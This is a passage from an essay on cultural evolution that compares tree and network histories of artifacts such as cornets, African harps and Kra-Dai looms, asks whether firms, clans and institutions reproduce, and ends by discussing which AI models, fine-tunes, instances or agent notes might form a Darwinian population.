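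A second source of information helped. As borrowing increased, the tree that best fitted the traits diverged from the societies' true history, as it did for the axes. Nobody knows the true history of real societies, but researchers can sometimes use languages or genes in its place. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* likewise advises researchers to draw on several lines of evidence when deciding which kind of tree to use.

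A tree can be useful even when there is borrowing. In *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?*, Greenhill, Currie and Gray (2009) simulated languages that borrowed words from one another. At realistic rates of borrowing, they still recovered nearly the right tree, although they tended to date the splits too recently.

### Cornets whose makers we know

We know the history of some artifacts without having to infer it. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge collects cornets, small relatives of the trumpet, and has studied who made them and when. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, he first placed 36 cornets on a tree using 17 traits. The result looked more like a bush, with bursts in which the same features appeared on many branches at once. Eldredge concluded that most methods for reconstructing the history of life are unsuitable for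 manufactured things. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets rather than a tree.

The network is weaker evidence than the instruments themselves. To build it, Tëmkin and Eldredge made two trees and an initial network from the same data, added that network's cross-links to one tree, and kept only the links supported by at least one trait in the other tree. According to the blog post, probably no one else could repeat this procedure.

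But there are clear historical cases of borrowing between lines. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell of the cornet from the right of the valves to the left, which made the instrument easier to hold. British makers adopted the change almost at once. By then a newer kind of valve was replacing an older one, but some firms still made cheap cornets with the old valves, and they moved the bells on these to the left too. The change had spread from the newer line of cornets to the older one, and a tree that only branches can't show this.

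Courtois's most popular cornet had a deep bend in its tubing, like a shepherd's crook, and rivals copied the design for almost fifty years. It went out of fashion around 1900 and nearly disappeared, but makers have since revived it.

These facts support Kroeber and Gould, but cornets were commercial products, so makers could buy a competitor's instrument and take it apart, and customers could compare rival instruments. A Turkmen girl who learned weaving from her mother had far fewer examples to copy. So the textile and cornet studies don't really contradict each other, since how people learn and sell probably determines how much their traditions merge. Even among musical instruments, Tëmkin and Eldredge used a tree to represent the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked relative of the zither, although a later study used a network.

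### Harps, looms and Polynesian words

Two studies from 2025 show how much the result can vary between features of an object. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* (Strauch, Lecointre and colleagues, 2025) compared 318 harps, nearly all African, using 83 features of their construction. The retention index was 0.71, and three large groups contained 97% of the African harps. One group was mainly from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, another from Uganda, and the third from Gabon and southern Cameroon.

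The harps' consistency index was only 0.09, so the features changed about eleven times the minimum possible number of times. Such a gap is common in large samples. *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026) reports indices of 0.85 and 0.10 for the world's scripts. The harps' tuning pegs changed shape especially often, and one detail had to change 38 times on the tree, probably because makers could shape the pegs as they liked without affecting the sound. Devices that alter the sound, such as buzzers, fitted the tree much better.

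Strauch and her colleagues correctly argue that random features could not have produced such an orderly tree. But the serious alternative to descent is borrowing between neighbours, which would also make harps from the same region resemble one another. The geography therefore supports the groups but does not show whether they arose by descent or borrowing.

Unlike the harp study, *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* (Buckley, Kopp and colleagues, 2025) has independent evidence to compare with its tree of artifacts. It compares 29 looms of the Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia with the languages of the people who use them. Women there usually learn to weave from a mother or an aunt. The loom and language trees were more alike than chance would explain, though some of their deepest branches differed. Since vocabulary doesn't determine how a loom is built, this agreement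 is better evidence of long descent than a high retention index.

The researchers also split the looms' features into two sets. The basic features, such as beams and frames, gave almost the same tree as the whole data set. The features that weavers use to make patterns gave a tree with little structure. The researchers think this is partly because weavers exchanged patterning devices freely, since many can be moved from one loom to another. They add that some looms have no complex patterning system. The patterning set had only 57 traits, compared with 159 in the basic set, which could also have made its tree less clear.

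Gray, Bryant and Greenhill describe a range of possibilities for how closely a culture's traits stay together. A culture might be as cohesive as a species. It might have a stable core while peripheral traits come and go, or consist of several bundles of traits, each with its own history. Or it might be a loose collection of traits that people pick up separately. These looms look most like a stable core with peripheral traits that are freely exchanged. Matthews, Tehrani and colleagues developed a test of whether sets of traits have separate histories and applied it to the textiles of Iranian tribes.

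Gray, Bryant and Greenhill also scored how much the vocabularies of related languages conflict with a tree, from 0 for an exact fit up to 1. Twelve Germanic languages averaged 0.23. The highest score among them, 0.29, belonged to Sranan, a language that African slaves in Surinam created partly from English and partly from Dutch. The Polynesian languages averaged 0.41, even though their speakers were spread across remote islands, probably because each group of islands once had a chain of overlapping dialects that broke up gradually. A population's history can therefore fit a tree poorly even without borrowing from distant groups.

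### The reply from bacteria and plants

Kroeber's and Gould's contrast also exaggerates how separate organisms are. Bacteria can pass genes to other species, and related plant species often interbreed. Solís-Lemus (2026), in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*, notes that a branching tree can't fully represent such histories, and describes the network methods that biologists have developed for them. Bacteria still evolve by natural selection. If a cell receives a gene for antibiotic resistance, it survives a dose that kills its neighbours, then divides and passes on the gene.

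Within a herd, each antelope has two parents and four grandparents, and lines of descent rejoin whenever distant cousins mate, so the herd's pedigree is a network. A tree appears only when we look at whole species. Lewontin's conditions for selection concern parents and offspring within a population, so they can hold for axes even if the history of axes looks nothing like a tree.

So a good tree is evidence of descent with modification, not of selection. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that such descent doesn't require anything like memes. The boatbuilder's burned kayaks would fit a perfect line of descent, although they never competed. The cornets' lines of descent merged constantly, even while makers and buyers were choosing among them.

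So neither borrowing between distant lineages nor the return of old designs prevents selection. Old plant variants can also return, since seeds can lie in the soil for decades before they sprout. The reply is less successful against the claim that artifacts have many parents. When a bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets nearly all its genes from that one cell, and anything it picks up elsewhere is an addition. An antelope gets half its genes from each parent. In both cases, the way the organism reproduces limits the number of parents and fixes roughly how much each contributes, whereas nothing sets these limits for the earlier designs that contribute to a jet engine.

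Some technology may still resemble the bacteria. Nguyen and Jeong (2026), in *Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution*, grouped 102,465 computer chips and related components into 45,996 design families. Where they could, they assigned each family one main parent, the most similar earlier family in its category. They then looked for functions, such as a particular way of exchanging data, that a family's ancestors had lacked but other chips already had, and found 1,462 possible cases of borrowing.

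In 173 of the 179 cases of borrowed functions that Nguyen and Jeong could follow, at least one descendant family had the same function within five years. If this is right, a borrowed function becomes heritable, much like a resistance gene in bacteria.

But the study can't establish that chips usually have one main parent, because its method allows only one. It also identifies parents by resemblance, which causes the same bias as with the smith's hammers. Only about 5% of the products had any record of these functions, so the true amount of borrowing could be much larger. Design documents that named the chip an engineer had started from would be much better evidence.

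### What borrowing damages

Even if selection can still operate despite extensive borrowing, a lineage may not keep its identity. Suppose a workshop bases each new kayak on its previous one but takes a tenth of the features, chosen at random, from other workshops. Parent and offspring always share about 90% of their features, which is enough inheritance for selection to act on. But although the line of kayaks is unbroken, less than half of the original design is left after seven generations, and less than a tenth after 22.

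Improvements can still accumulate when workshops borrow from one another, because each improvement spreads through the whole population of kayaks instead of staying in one workshop's line. Borrowing may even help. Without it, a builder with an excellent hull and a bad rudder would have to wait until someone in her own workshop invented a better rudder.

However, borrowing can break up features that work only together. Suppose half the kayaks have a wide hull and a long paddle, and the other half have a narrow hull and a short paddle. Both combinations work well, but a long paddle is clumsy with a narrow hull, and a short paddle can't reach the water from a wide hull. If each builder copied her hull from one randomly chosen kayak and her paddle from another, about half the new kayaks would work badly, even though the builders copied only from kayaks that worked well.

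Sensible builders would avoid this by copying the hull and paddle as a set, and weavers seem to do something similar. Buckley and his colleagues found that certain parts of looms tend to occur together. For example, an overhead frame holds a heavy comb that the weaver uses to beat the threads into place, and the comb would be much less useful without the frame. Packages like this make trees harder to interpret, but they help selection because a successful combination's offspring succeed for the same reason.

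Borrowing also makes it unclear how much credit a parent should get for its offspring's success. Imagine that British firms made 1,000 cornets in one year, each modelled on one of their own earlier cornets but with the bell moved to the left, as on Courtois's cornet. If we count only main parents, Courtois's cornet has no offspring among the 1,000. If we divide the credit for each new cornet equally among 20 features, Courtois's cornet gets a twentieth of the credit for each, which adds up to 50 cornets. If we count bells, its left-hand bell has 1,000 descendants.

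As with the kayak builders' pupils, the Price equation gives a different measure of selection for each of these counts. The choice between them is less arbitrary if we ask what the makers copied as a unit. They copied the position of the bell by itself, so it was the bell position that reproduced so well, just as a resistance gene can spread through several species of bacteria while most of their other genes do not. By the same reasoning, when firms copied Courtois's whole shepherd's crook model, the complete cornet reproduced. Where borrowing is widespread, the Darwinian individual therefore tends to be the largest part or package that makers still copy together, rather than the whole artifact.

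## Firms, institutions and cultural groups as members of a population

People sometimes copy an entire organization at once. When a bakery chain opens a branch, it copies its recipes, kitchen layout and staff training methods. But many institutions never do anything this close to reproducing. A bank may grow, take over a rival, sell a division and survive for two hundred years without any other bank descending from it. If cautious banks outlast reckless ones, we can ask whether that is selection, and whether it acts on banks, banking practices or bankers.

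### Routines and the firms that carry them

Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes a firm's routines as its genes. A routine is an organization's settled way of doing something, such as getting bread from the oven to the shelves by 7 a.m. It depends on habits that fit together. The baker takes out the last tray, which prompts an assistant to start slicing, which prompts the driver to load the van. If the assistant leaves, a replacement learns the job from the others, so the routine can outlast everyone who performs it. Firms with profitable routines tend to expand while others shrink, so their routines come to account for more of the industry.

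Other theorists thought that selection acts on whole organizations. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed an alternative to the dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. They argued that organizations have too much inertia to adapt in this way, so models of competition and selection may suit them better. If restaurants rarely change what they do, a town's mix of restaurants will change mainly because some close and different ones open. This approach became known as organizational ecology. Later researchers in the field gave changes within existing organizations as much weight as foundings and failures.

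In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) tried to fit routines and firms into one Darwinian scheme, in which routines are replicators and firms are interactors, so a firm's success or failure affects how many copies its routines leave. According to Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, Nelson and Winter used biology only as a source of helpful analogies, whereas Hodgson and his collaborators claim that firms and organisms undergo the same general process.

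Hodgson and Knudsen adopt Sperber's three conditions for replication and a fourth from Aunger, that one thing must give rise to two or more. Routines can meet all four, as when employees take a routine to a new employer, consultants carry it from client to client, or managers build a second plant and train its workers to run it like the first. They concede that organizations may be worse at imitating one another than people are, because people's ability to imitate evolved over millions of years, while complex organizations are very recent.

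They also distinguish two processes that people call selection. Subset selection only sorts existing things, as when Price's shopper keeps some apples, while in successor selection some things leave more copies than others. The history of synthetic dyes illustrates the difference. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms developed industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900. Any British dye makers that closed were eliminated by subset selection. British and American firms later copied the German laboratories on a large scale, which was successor selection.

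Hodgson and Knudsen decide whether the interactor is the firm, rather than the team or the worker, by looking at what disappears when a firm does. A firm's routines usually disappear when it goes bankrupt, but its workers' personal habits don't, so the habits aren't parts of the firm in the relevant sense. A production team usually breaks up when its firm does, so it isn't independent enough to be an interactor.

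Takeovers are harder to classify. Hodgson and Knudsen don't count a takeover as the death of the firm, because much of its property, staff and structure can survive inside the buyer. But they also report that an acquired firm's routines rarely survive intact. A firm can therefore survive by their definition while its routines are lost, and we would then learn little about which routines succeeded by counting the surviving firms.

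Scholz and Reydon have a more basic objection, which they had already made against organizational ecology. Biologists treat a population as a community whose members are connected by reproduction, whereas these theories define a population of firms by the traits its members share. If only firms that mainly sell bread belong to the population of bakeries, a bakery that turns into a café leaves the population instead of evolving within it, so nothing very new can evolve. This is a good objection to the definition, but we could instead define the population by descent, so that it includes the café and any other firm that copied the bakery's routines. That would require evidence of who copied whom, which is much harder to get than a list of what each firm sells.

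### A chain and a family bakery

Suppose two bakeries each start with one shop and ten workers. One becomes a chain of eight shops with ten workers each, while the other expands its only shop until eighty people work there. The two have done equally well by size, but the chain's way of running a bakery can now change in different ways in different shops at the same time, as a kayak design can when it has many copies.

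If each shop tries one new idea a year, and one idea in ten is an improvement, the family bakery finds an improvement every ten years on average. The chain, with eight shops, has a 57% chance of finding at least one in any given year, and averages eight in ten years. Its shops can then copy the improvements from one another. The family could test several recipes at once in its shop, but it couldn't test eight ways of running the whole business. The family also takes a greater risk, because an idea bad enough to close one of the chain's shops would put the family out of business.

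Whether the chain's shops are Darwinian individuals depends on how the chain opens new ones. If it models each new shop on its best existing one, the new shops are that shop's offspring. If every shop follows a manual from headquarters, the shops are only siblings and none is another's parent, as with kayaks built from the same plans.

Hodgson and Knudsen define a firm by its legal identity, so their answer depends partly on law. If the chain owns all its shops, it is one firm and one interactor. If the shops are franchises with separate owners, there may be eight interactors, unless the shops depend too heavily on the franchisor to qualify. But the copying could be the same in both cases, so legal form seems a poor guide to what has reproduced.

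Firms can also have offspring without intending to. Klepper and Sleeper found that spin-off companies in the laser industry inherited capabilities from the companies they came from. Some reproduction happens even inside the family bakery, where new workers pick up habits from older ones. Those habits could form a Darwinian population even though the bakery grows without reproducing.

### How groups stay different

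A village or a tribe can also have customs that outlast its members. Theorists of cultural group selection think that some customs, such as sharing food, became common because groups that had them did better than groups that didn't. This requires groups to stay different from one another, which is difficult if people move between them.

Suppose 90% of the people in one village share their harvest, but only 10% do in another village of the same size. Each generation, a tenth of each village moves to the other. If nobody changes their ways and children copy their parents, the gap between the villages shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64 after one generation, 51 after two, and less than 9 after ten.

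Now suppose that each young person instead observes three random villagers and does what most of them do. When the migrants arrive, the proportion who share in the first village falls to 82%, but 91% of the next generation share. The villages eventually settle at about 94% and 6%, further apart than they started, even though migration never stops.

Norms can have a similar effect. If villagers shun anyone who doesn't share, and doing so does the villagers themselves little harm, sharing can remain common. But punishment can stabilize almost any custom, including a harmful one. Dialects and styles of dress also help keep groups different, because they show people whom to copy. Bell and colleagues compared survey answers with genetic data and found that the share of variation that lies between neighbouring populations is about ten times as large for culture as for genes.

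On Godfrey-Smith's view, a behaviour has no parent if people adopt it because it is common. But Abrantes argues that this way of learning makes groups better candidates for Darwinian individuals, because it reduces the differences within each group while preserving those between groups. Similarly, the cells in an animal's body are nearly identical genetically, while different animals vary. However, similar members don't necessarily form a cohesive whole. Hodgson and Knudsen (2007) argue in *From Group Selection to Organizational Interactors* that organizations are more than groups because they have routines.

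A custom that benefits groups can spread in three ways. Groups that have it may grow and split into daughter groups while others break up. Less successful groups may imitate more successful ones, or people may leave badly run groups for better ones and adopt the customs they find there. Groups reproduce only when they split. When they imitate one another, the custom reproduces but the groups do not, and when people move, the successful group grows without reproducing.

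A group can also grow because its members have more children. Differences in birth rates, more than conversions, caused the main shifts in the relative size of Protestant churches in the United States during the 20th century. This is selection among people who pass their religion on to their children, and it doesn't require the churches themselves to reproduce.

### Clan warfare in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used evidence from New Guinea to estimate how fast selection among groups could work. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports their figures for clan extinction. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35% of men died in warfare, 18% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. The rates for New Guinea's ethnic groups ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

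A clan typically went extinct when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. If these refugees adopted their hosts' customs, the defeated clan's customs disappeared even though most of its people survived.

Soltis and colleagues estimated that, at these rates, a custom that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of the groups in a region. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose one clan in ten has a helpful custom. In each generation, 16.7% of the clans without the custom break up, but none of those with it do. The remaining clans, all equally likely to split, then do so until the original number is restored. After 24 generations, or 600 years, 90% of clans have the custom. If clans with the custom also break up, but half as often as the others, reaching 90% takes about 1,150 years. At the lowest extinction rate,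 1.6%, even a custom that gives complete protection takes about 6,800 years.

Selection of this kind could have mattered over the ten thousand years since farming began, but it is too slow to explain customs that spread within a lifetime. The estimates also measure only how often clans disappeared, not why. If clans died out because they had fewer men or worse land, the extinction rate could be high without any selection for customs.

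Turchin objects that although clans often disappeared, the larger groups that share a language rarely did, since more than 1,000 languages survive in New Guinea. Clans mostly fought others that spoke the same language. Turchin concludes that cultural group selection was very weak there, and that this is why intense warfare didn't produce large states. There may also have been little selection among clans. Neighbouring clans with the same language probably shared many customs, so replacing one with another may often have changed very little.

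Carlos Santana and colleagues objected in 2016 that groups rarely reproduce whole cultures. Less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and group selection may not explain which ones. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine elements of different religions. If a defeated people adopts the victors' god but keeps its own festivals, belief in the god has reproduced but the victors' culture as a whole has not. The objection is strongest when groups imitate one another. It is weaker when a clan splits, because both halves start with nearly all the original clan's customs.

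### Selection by persistence alone

Some philosophers and biologists, including Frédéric Bouchard and W. Ford Doolittle, argue that selection doesn't need reproduction, because things can also differ in how long they last. One of their examples is Pando, a grove of aspens that is a single plant and has lasted for thousands of years by growing new trunks. Another is the nitrogen cycle, which has continued for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry it out have changed. Many institutions are similar. A monastery can keep the same rule for centuries while monks die and others join.

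Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, goes further and argues that selection can build adaptations even in a population of one. The main example, based on one by Dawkins, is a single lock that has no offspring. It has 23 wheels, each of which can show any of 26 letters. If someone spins all the wheels at random once a second, finding the right combination takes about 10²⁵ years on average. But if each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, it takes no more than about ten minutes on average.

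Arthur gives three conditions for such cumulative selection. An entity's features must vary randomly over time, some of its states must last longer than others, and changes must not be so frequent that they destroy earlier gains. Filtering existing things isn't enough. If we pour beads through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have given the same result. Similarly, if banks never change their practices, those that survive a century of financial crises may be unusually cautious, but they are no more cautious than they were at the start.

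The lock improves steadily because the correct wheels stop, and an institution likewise needs some way to keep what works. In the family bakery, the owners notice that a new recipe sells badly and go back to the old one. This is selection among recipes, and the bakery is only where it happens. If nobody corrects mistakes, the business survives a harmful change only if the change disappears by itself in time.

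Abrantes reports that Godfrey-Smith treats growth and persistence without reproduction as marginal cases. Godfrey-Smith holds that significant cultural group selection requires differences in reproduction, though he admits that the border between reproduction and mere persistence is vague. One reason to treat persistence as marginal is that, without reproduction, lost members are not replaced, so the population shrinks until there is nothing left to select.

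Godfrey-Smith also points out that a further improvement is more likely once a useful variant has spread. Suppose there are a thousand guilds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade of discovering a better way to train apprentices. A second improvement is just as hard to find, but only guilds that already have the first can find it. If the guild that discovers the first improvement survives but no other guild copies it, the chance of the second being found is 0.1% per decade. If 500 guilds have copied its training, the chance that at least one of them finds the second is 39% per decade.

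Abrantes suggests that we could treat persistence as a form of reproduction suited to cultural groups. But this would give the same name to two processes that differ greatly in how fast they can build up improvements. Arthur avoids the problem by letting biologists reserve "evolution" for populations that reproduce, and suggests that other cases might be called "learning", a name that seems to fit the family bakery well.

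Persistence can still affect which practices are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson that includes how long people keep a trait as well as how readily they take it up. If four firms adopt a routine each year and keep it for ten years, about 40 will be using it at any time. If ten firms adopt another each year but drop it after two, only about 20 will. A historian who saw only that the first routine was more common might wrongly infer that more firms had copied it.

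### Institutions that reproduce and institutions that last

Clans that split, shops modelled on earlier shops and companies founded by another firm's former employees are the clearest cases of institutions with parents. Family firms that only grow and banks that absorb their rivals persist without reproducing. The same is mostly true of empires, although parts of them may reproduce. Roman law, for example, which the Church had preserved, gained a descendant in medieval Genoa centuries after the western Roman Empire ended. Genoese merchants had long relied on one another's personal reputations, but when they became too busy to keep track of these, they adopted a formal legal system modelled on Roman law.

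How much an institution can improve without offspring depends on how quickly and safely it can test a change. A family bakery can try a new loaf for a week and drop it if customers don't like it. But it can test its rule for choosing an heir only about once in thirty years, and a bad heir may ruin the business before anyone can change the rule. The family might still find a good rule through foresight or luck, but selection can improve such rules step by step only if there are many firms and new ones copy the rules of the survivors.

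## What could inherit and reproduce among AI systems

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy the model in minutes. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. It consists mainly of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training. Developers who need a model for a particular job usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on new examples. Gilestro (2026) reports in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, passed three million models by 2026, and that most of the models on such sites derive from a few originals.

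AI systems involve so much copying and variation that it would be surprising if nothing among them formed a Darwinian population. As with bakeries and kayaks, though, we first have to decide what to count as members of the population.

### Five candidates

An instance is a running copy of a model, and one model can have thousands of instances at once. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps. It usually has written instructions and may have a memory, such as a file of notes that it adds to as it works.

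| Member | Reproduction | Variation | Inheritance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of a model's weights | Somebody copies the file | None between exact copies, but copies of different models differ | Exact |
| A fine-tuned model | Somebody trains a model further and keeps the result as a new model | Different examples and training settings | The child starts from its parent's weights |
| A model lineage | A branch splits off, and developers continue it separately | Different weights, data and training methods | Each branch starts with what its ancestors had |
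| A running instance | Somebody starts another instance | Different inputs and instructions | The new instance gets the stored weights, but not what earlier instances experienced |
| An agent's instructions and memory | A person or an agent copies the text to another agent | Edits and new notes | The wording can be exact, but its effect depends on the model that reads it |

Exact copies of one model can't evolve by selection among themselves, because they don't vary. But if people copy model A more often than model B, A's share rises, as the share of a faster-reproducing strain of bacteria would. Selection would stop once A had replaced B, but fine-tuning supplies new variants. So it makes sense to treat copies and fine-tuned models as one population, in which some offspring are identical to their parent and others aren't.

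A lineage is less suitable as the individual in a Darwinian population. Every model with descendants founds a lineage, so small lineages sit inside larger ones, and a new model would add to every lineage that contains it. A lineage that gains a model seems to have grown rather than reproduced. Like a design, a lineage resembles a species more than an individual animal.

Running instances usually fail the test for parenthood that we applied to hammers. If one instance had spent the day on different conversations, the next would still start with the same weights. The stored weights file is the parent, and the instances are siblings, like kayaks built from the same plans. An instance can influence later ones only indirectly, for example if developers train the next model on its conversations.

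Notes are one route of inheritance among AI agents. Suppose a shop uses ten agents to answer customers. One of them records that complaints end sooner when it offers a refund before anyone asks, and the manager copies its notes to the other nine. The notes now have nine offspring, although nobody has changed any model's weights. If the shop later switches to another company's model but keeps the notes, they outlast the model that wrote them. They could therefore be Darwinian individuals in their own right, as written plans for kayaks could. But if each agent reads everyone's notes and writes its own summary, every summary has ten parents, and it soon becomes hard to trace any one piece of advice to its source.

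All five candidates normally depend on people or other software to copy them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, a small language model that outputs a copy of its own "genome", the program that defines it. The copies vary and pass on their differences. The simplest version copied itself too accurately for selection to improve it, so the researchers built one that rarely makes an exact copy and let it evolve in a population. These models still need a computer to run them, so their reproduction is scaffolded, but less than it would be if somebody else had to copy their files.

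### Counting models or counting instances

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models and model lineages as the things that evolve. Models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, train successors from them, or distill them by training other models to imitate their output. Changes in design, data and training methods act as mutations.

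Dalla Riva has good reason to class training itself as development rather than evolution. Training changes the weights in a long series of small steps, and at each step the new weights replace the old ones, so no rival sets of weights compete.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify as development or reproduction. If a company fine-tunes its only model and deletes the earlier version, we could say the model has developed. If the company keeps both versions and people build on either, the earlier one has reproduced. In both cases, the later version inherits what the earlier one learned, because it starts from the earlier one's trained weights. Gilestro remarks that weight files make Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics trivial.

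In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count the population in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting months to a year, and an instance's offspring are the instances bought with its resources in the next cycle. A lineage consists of instances that share a heritable policy, meaning a tendency to act in certain ways. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), uses as its benchmark the Darwinian case, in which each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change.

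Counting instances and counting models can give opposite results. Suppose model A grows from 900 instances to 1,800 in one cycle, while model B stays at 100. In the same cycle, other developers fine-tune B into five new models, and nobody builds on A. A has reproduced more than B if we count instances, but less if we count new models as offspring.

Lo and Zhao's definition also treats some growth as reproduction. If a company replaces a model with one that needs ten times the computing power, each copy of the new model counts as ten individuals. By the same logic, the family bakery would count as eight bakeries once it had eighty workers. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their population size measures computing power rather than the number of models.

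Lo and Zhao's choice of individual affects their main result, which is that selection can favour lineages in which some instances help people. Suppose a selfish instance leaves three successors in a normal cycle and a helpful one leaves one. Every fourth cycle, a failure wipes out the selfish instances, while people restore the helpful ones. An entirely selfish lineage dies out at the first failure, and an entirely helpful one never grows. A lineage in which half the instances help in each cycle doubles three times and then halves, ending four times as large. This works only if instances of the same lineage act independently. If they all make the same choice in a given cycle, a selfish choice during a failure ends the lineage. Lo and Zhao assume independence, which is plausible for copies working on unrelated tasks but less so for copies of one model that face the same situation.

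New instances of a model get their traits from stored weights, so it is better to treat the weights as the parents and the number of instances as one measure of the weights' success. Counting instances is still a reasonable way to measure how common a behaviour is, since a model that runs a million times a day affects more people than one nobody uses.

### Four conditions for a population of models

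Dalla Riva argues that AI models form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

1. New models inherit much of their structure from parent models, whether in weights, network design, training recipe or training data.
2. Inherited changes make lineages differ in which situations their models can tell apart.
3. Developers are more likely to copy, keep or build on lineages that do better in use.
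4. Doing better means that the whole model performs well across the relevant range of tasks.

Fine-tuned models easily meet the inheritance condition. But Dalla Riva's list of what models can inherit is too broad. If two companies separately train models on the same web pages, the models share data, but neither descends from the other. When only a training recipe passes from one model to the next, the recipe may be a better candidate than the model for the individual in a Darwinian population.

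Models also differ in what they can do, even within a family fine-tuned from the same ancestor. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) reports tests of over 2,000 models from Hugging Face. Every family tested included unpopular models that performed better overall than the popular base versions.

That result supports the condition about variation but raises doubts about whether success leads to copying. An excellent model that nobody notices, like Shy Simon's gadget, doesn't get copied. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to software and research papers. Dalla Riva's condition can still hold, because it requires only that better models have a better chance of being copied. But if people choose models largely for their documentation, then selection acts partly on the documentation.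 Popularity is also an imperfect measure of reproduction, since people can download or like a model without building on it.

The condition about whole models often seems to fail. Someone who needs a model to summarize letters has little reason to care about its arithmetic. Developers can also share an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives a model a particular skill without changing its original weights. If many people add the same adapter to different models, the adapter has reproduced, much as the cornet's left-hand bell did.

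To apply the standard equations of population genetics, Dalla Riva adds stricter assumptions, including that a model's success doesn't depend on which rivals are present and that the tasks stay roughly the same. Both probably fail for commercial models, because a good coding model can lose most of its users when a better one appears, and users keep finding new tasks. Dalla Riva says the assumptions are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets.

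Dalla Riva is less worried about foresight and borrowing because they can speed up improvement without changing what counts as a good model. That may be right about where the population ends up, but if engineers can see what a model lacks and add it directly, selection among models explains less of the improvement, as it does with hooks and clocks.

### Breeding training recipes

Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small language models with a Wright–Fisher simulation, which keeps the population the same size and picks each new member's parent at random from the previous generation. To add selection, the researcher gives fitter members a better chance of being picked.

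The models learned from code in the programming language Lisp, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. Their heritable trait was the share of their training code, from 0 to 1, that kept its brackets. The rest had its brackets removed. Dalla Riva measured how much better each model predicted correct code than code with shuffled brackets. Models with a share of 0 scored −0.002, which means they predicted both about equally well. Those with a share of 0.1 scored 0.46, and those with a share of 1 scored 0.78.

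Selection for this score raised the average share from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. In a related test, the training text could include labels marking whether the brackets matched, and selection raised the average share of labelled text from 0.46 to 0.92. In a separate check, about 96% of the changes that selection produced fell within the range that should contain 95% of them under the Wright–Fisher model, so the simulation behaved as the theory predicts. Selection favoured better models weakly but persistently.

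These results show that selection can improve models when a researcher makes better scores lead to more offspring. They don't show that this happens on Hugging Face, just as DarwinTunes didn't show that ordinary music evolves through listeners' ratings. The heritable trait was part of a training recipe, and the models' performance determined which recipes had offspring, so the experiment resembles one in which kayak builders copy the plans of the fastest boats.

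### Family resemblance without genes

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can record which model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own.

The "genes" that Laufer and colleagues compared were metadata, such as a model's licence, languages and type of task, and, in a separate analysis, the text of its description. They did not compare weights or behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, or retrain it thoroughly without updating its description. The study therefore measures how models' metadata changes, which may be a poor guide to how the models themselves change.

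With that limitation, related models had more similar metadata than randomly chosen ones, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child inherited its parent's traits with random errors, we would expect the opposite, because two siblings would differ by two sets of errors and a parent and child by only one.

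A shared pull can explain this. Suppose a trait shifts by *d* from parent to child on average, and children scatter around that average with variance σ². The average squared difference between parent and child is then

*d*² + σ²

Both siblings have the same shift, so it cancels when we compare them, and only their separate errors remain. The average squared difference between siblings is therefore

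2σ²

Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent when *d*² is greater than σ². The song that drifted towards 100 beats a minute shows this attraction. If two singers learn it from someone who sings it at 140, both will aim for 120, with errors of about 5, so *d* is −20 and σ is 5. The average squared difference is 425 between teacher and pupil but only 50 between the pupils. Without the pull towards 100, the average between teacher and pupil would be 25, and the average between the pupils would still be 50.

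Laufer and colleagues found several shifts of this kind. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and the child's licence was usually more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Task labels changed in 23% of cases, again mostly in consistent directions. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English or a few others. Children's descriptions were about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derived models' descriptions mentioned automatic generation.

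Sibling models may look alike partly because of how they are documented. A fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag that names its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. Software that writes descriptions from a template can also make siblings look alike. Large families dominate the comparison, because a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings.

In Price equation terms, comparing children with their parents measures transformation. It doesn't measure selection, such as whether models with permissive licences have more children. The two could even work in opposite directions. If people prefer to build on popular models, which tend to have long descriptions, selection favours long descriptions while developers keep shortening them. Nettle's singers similarly admired unpredictable songs and then simplified them.

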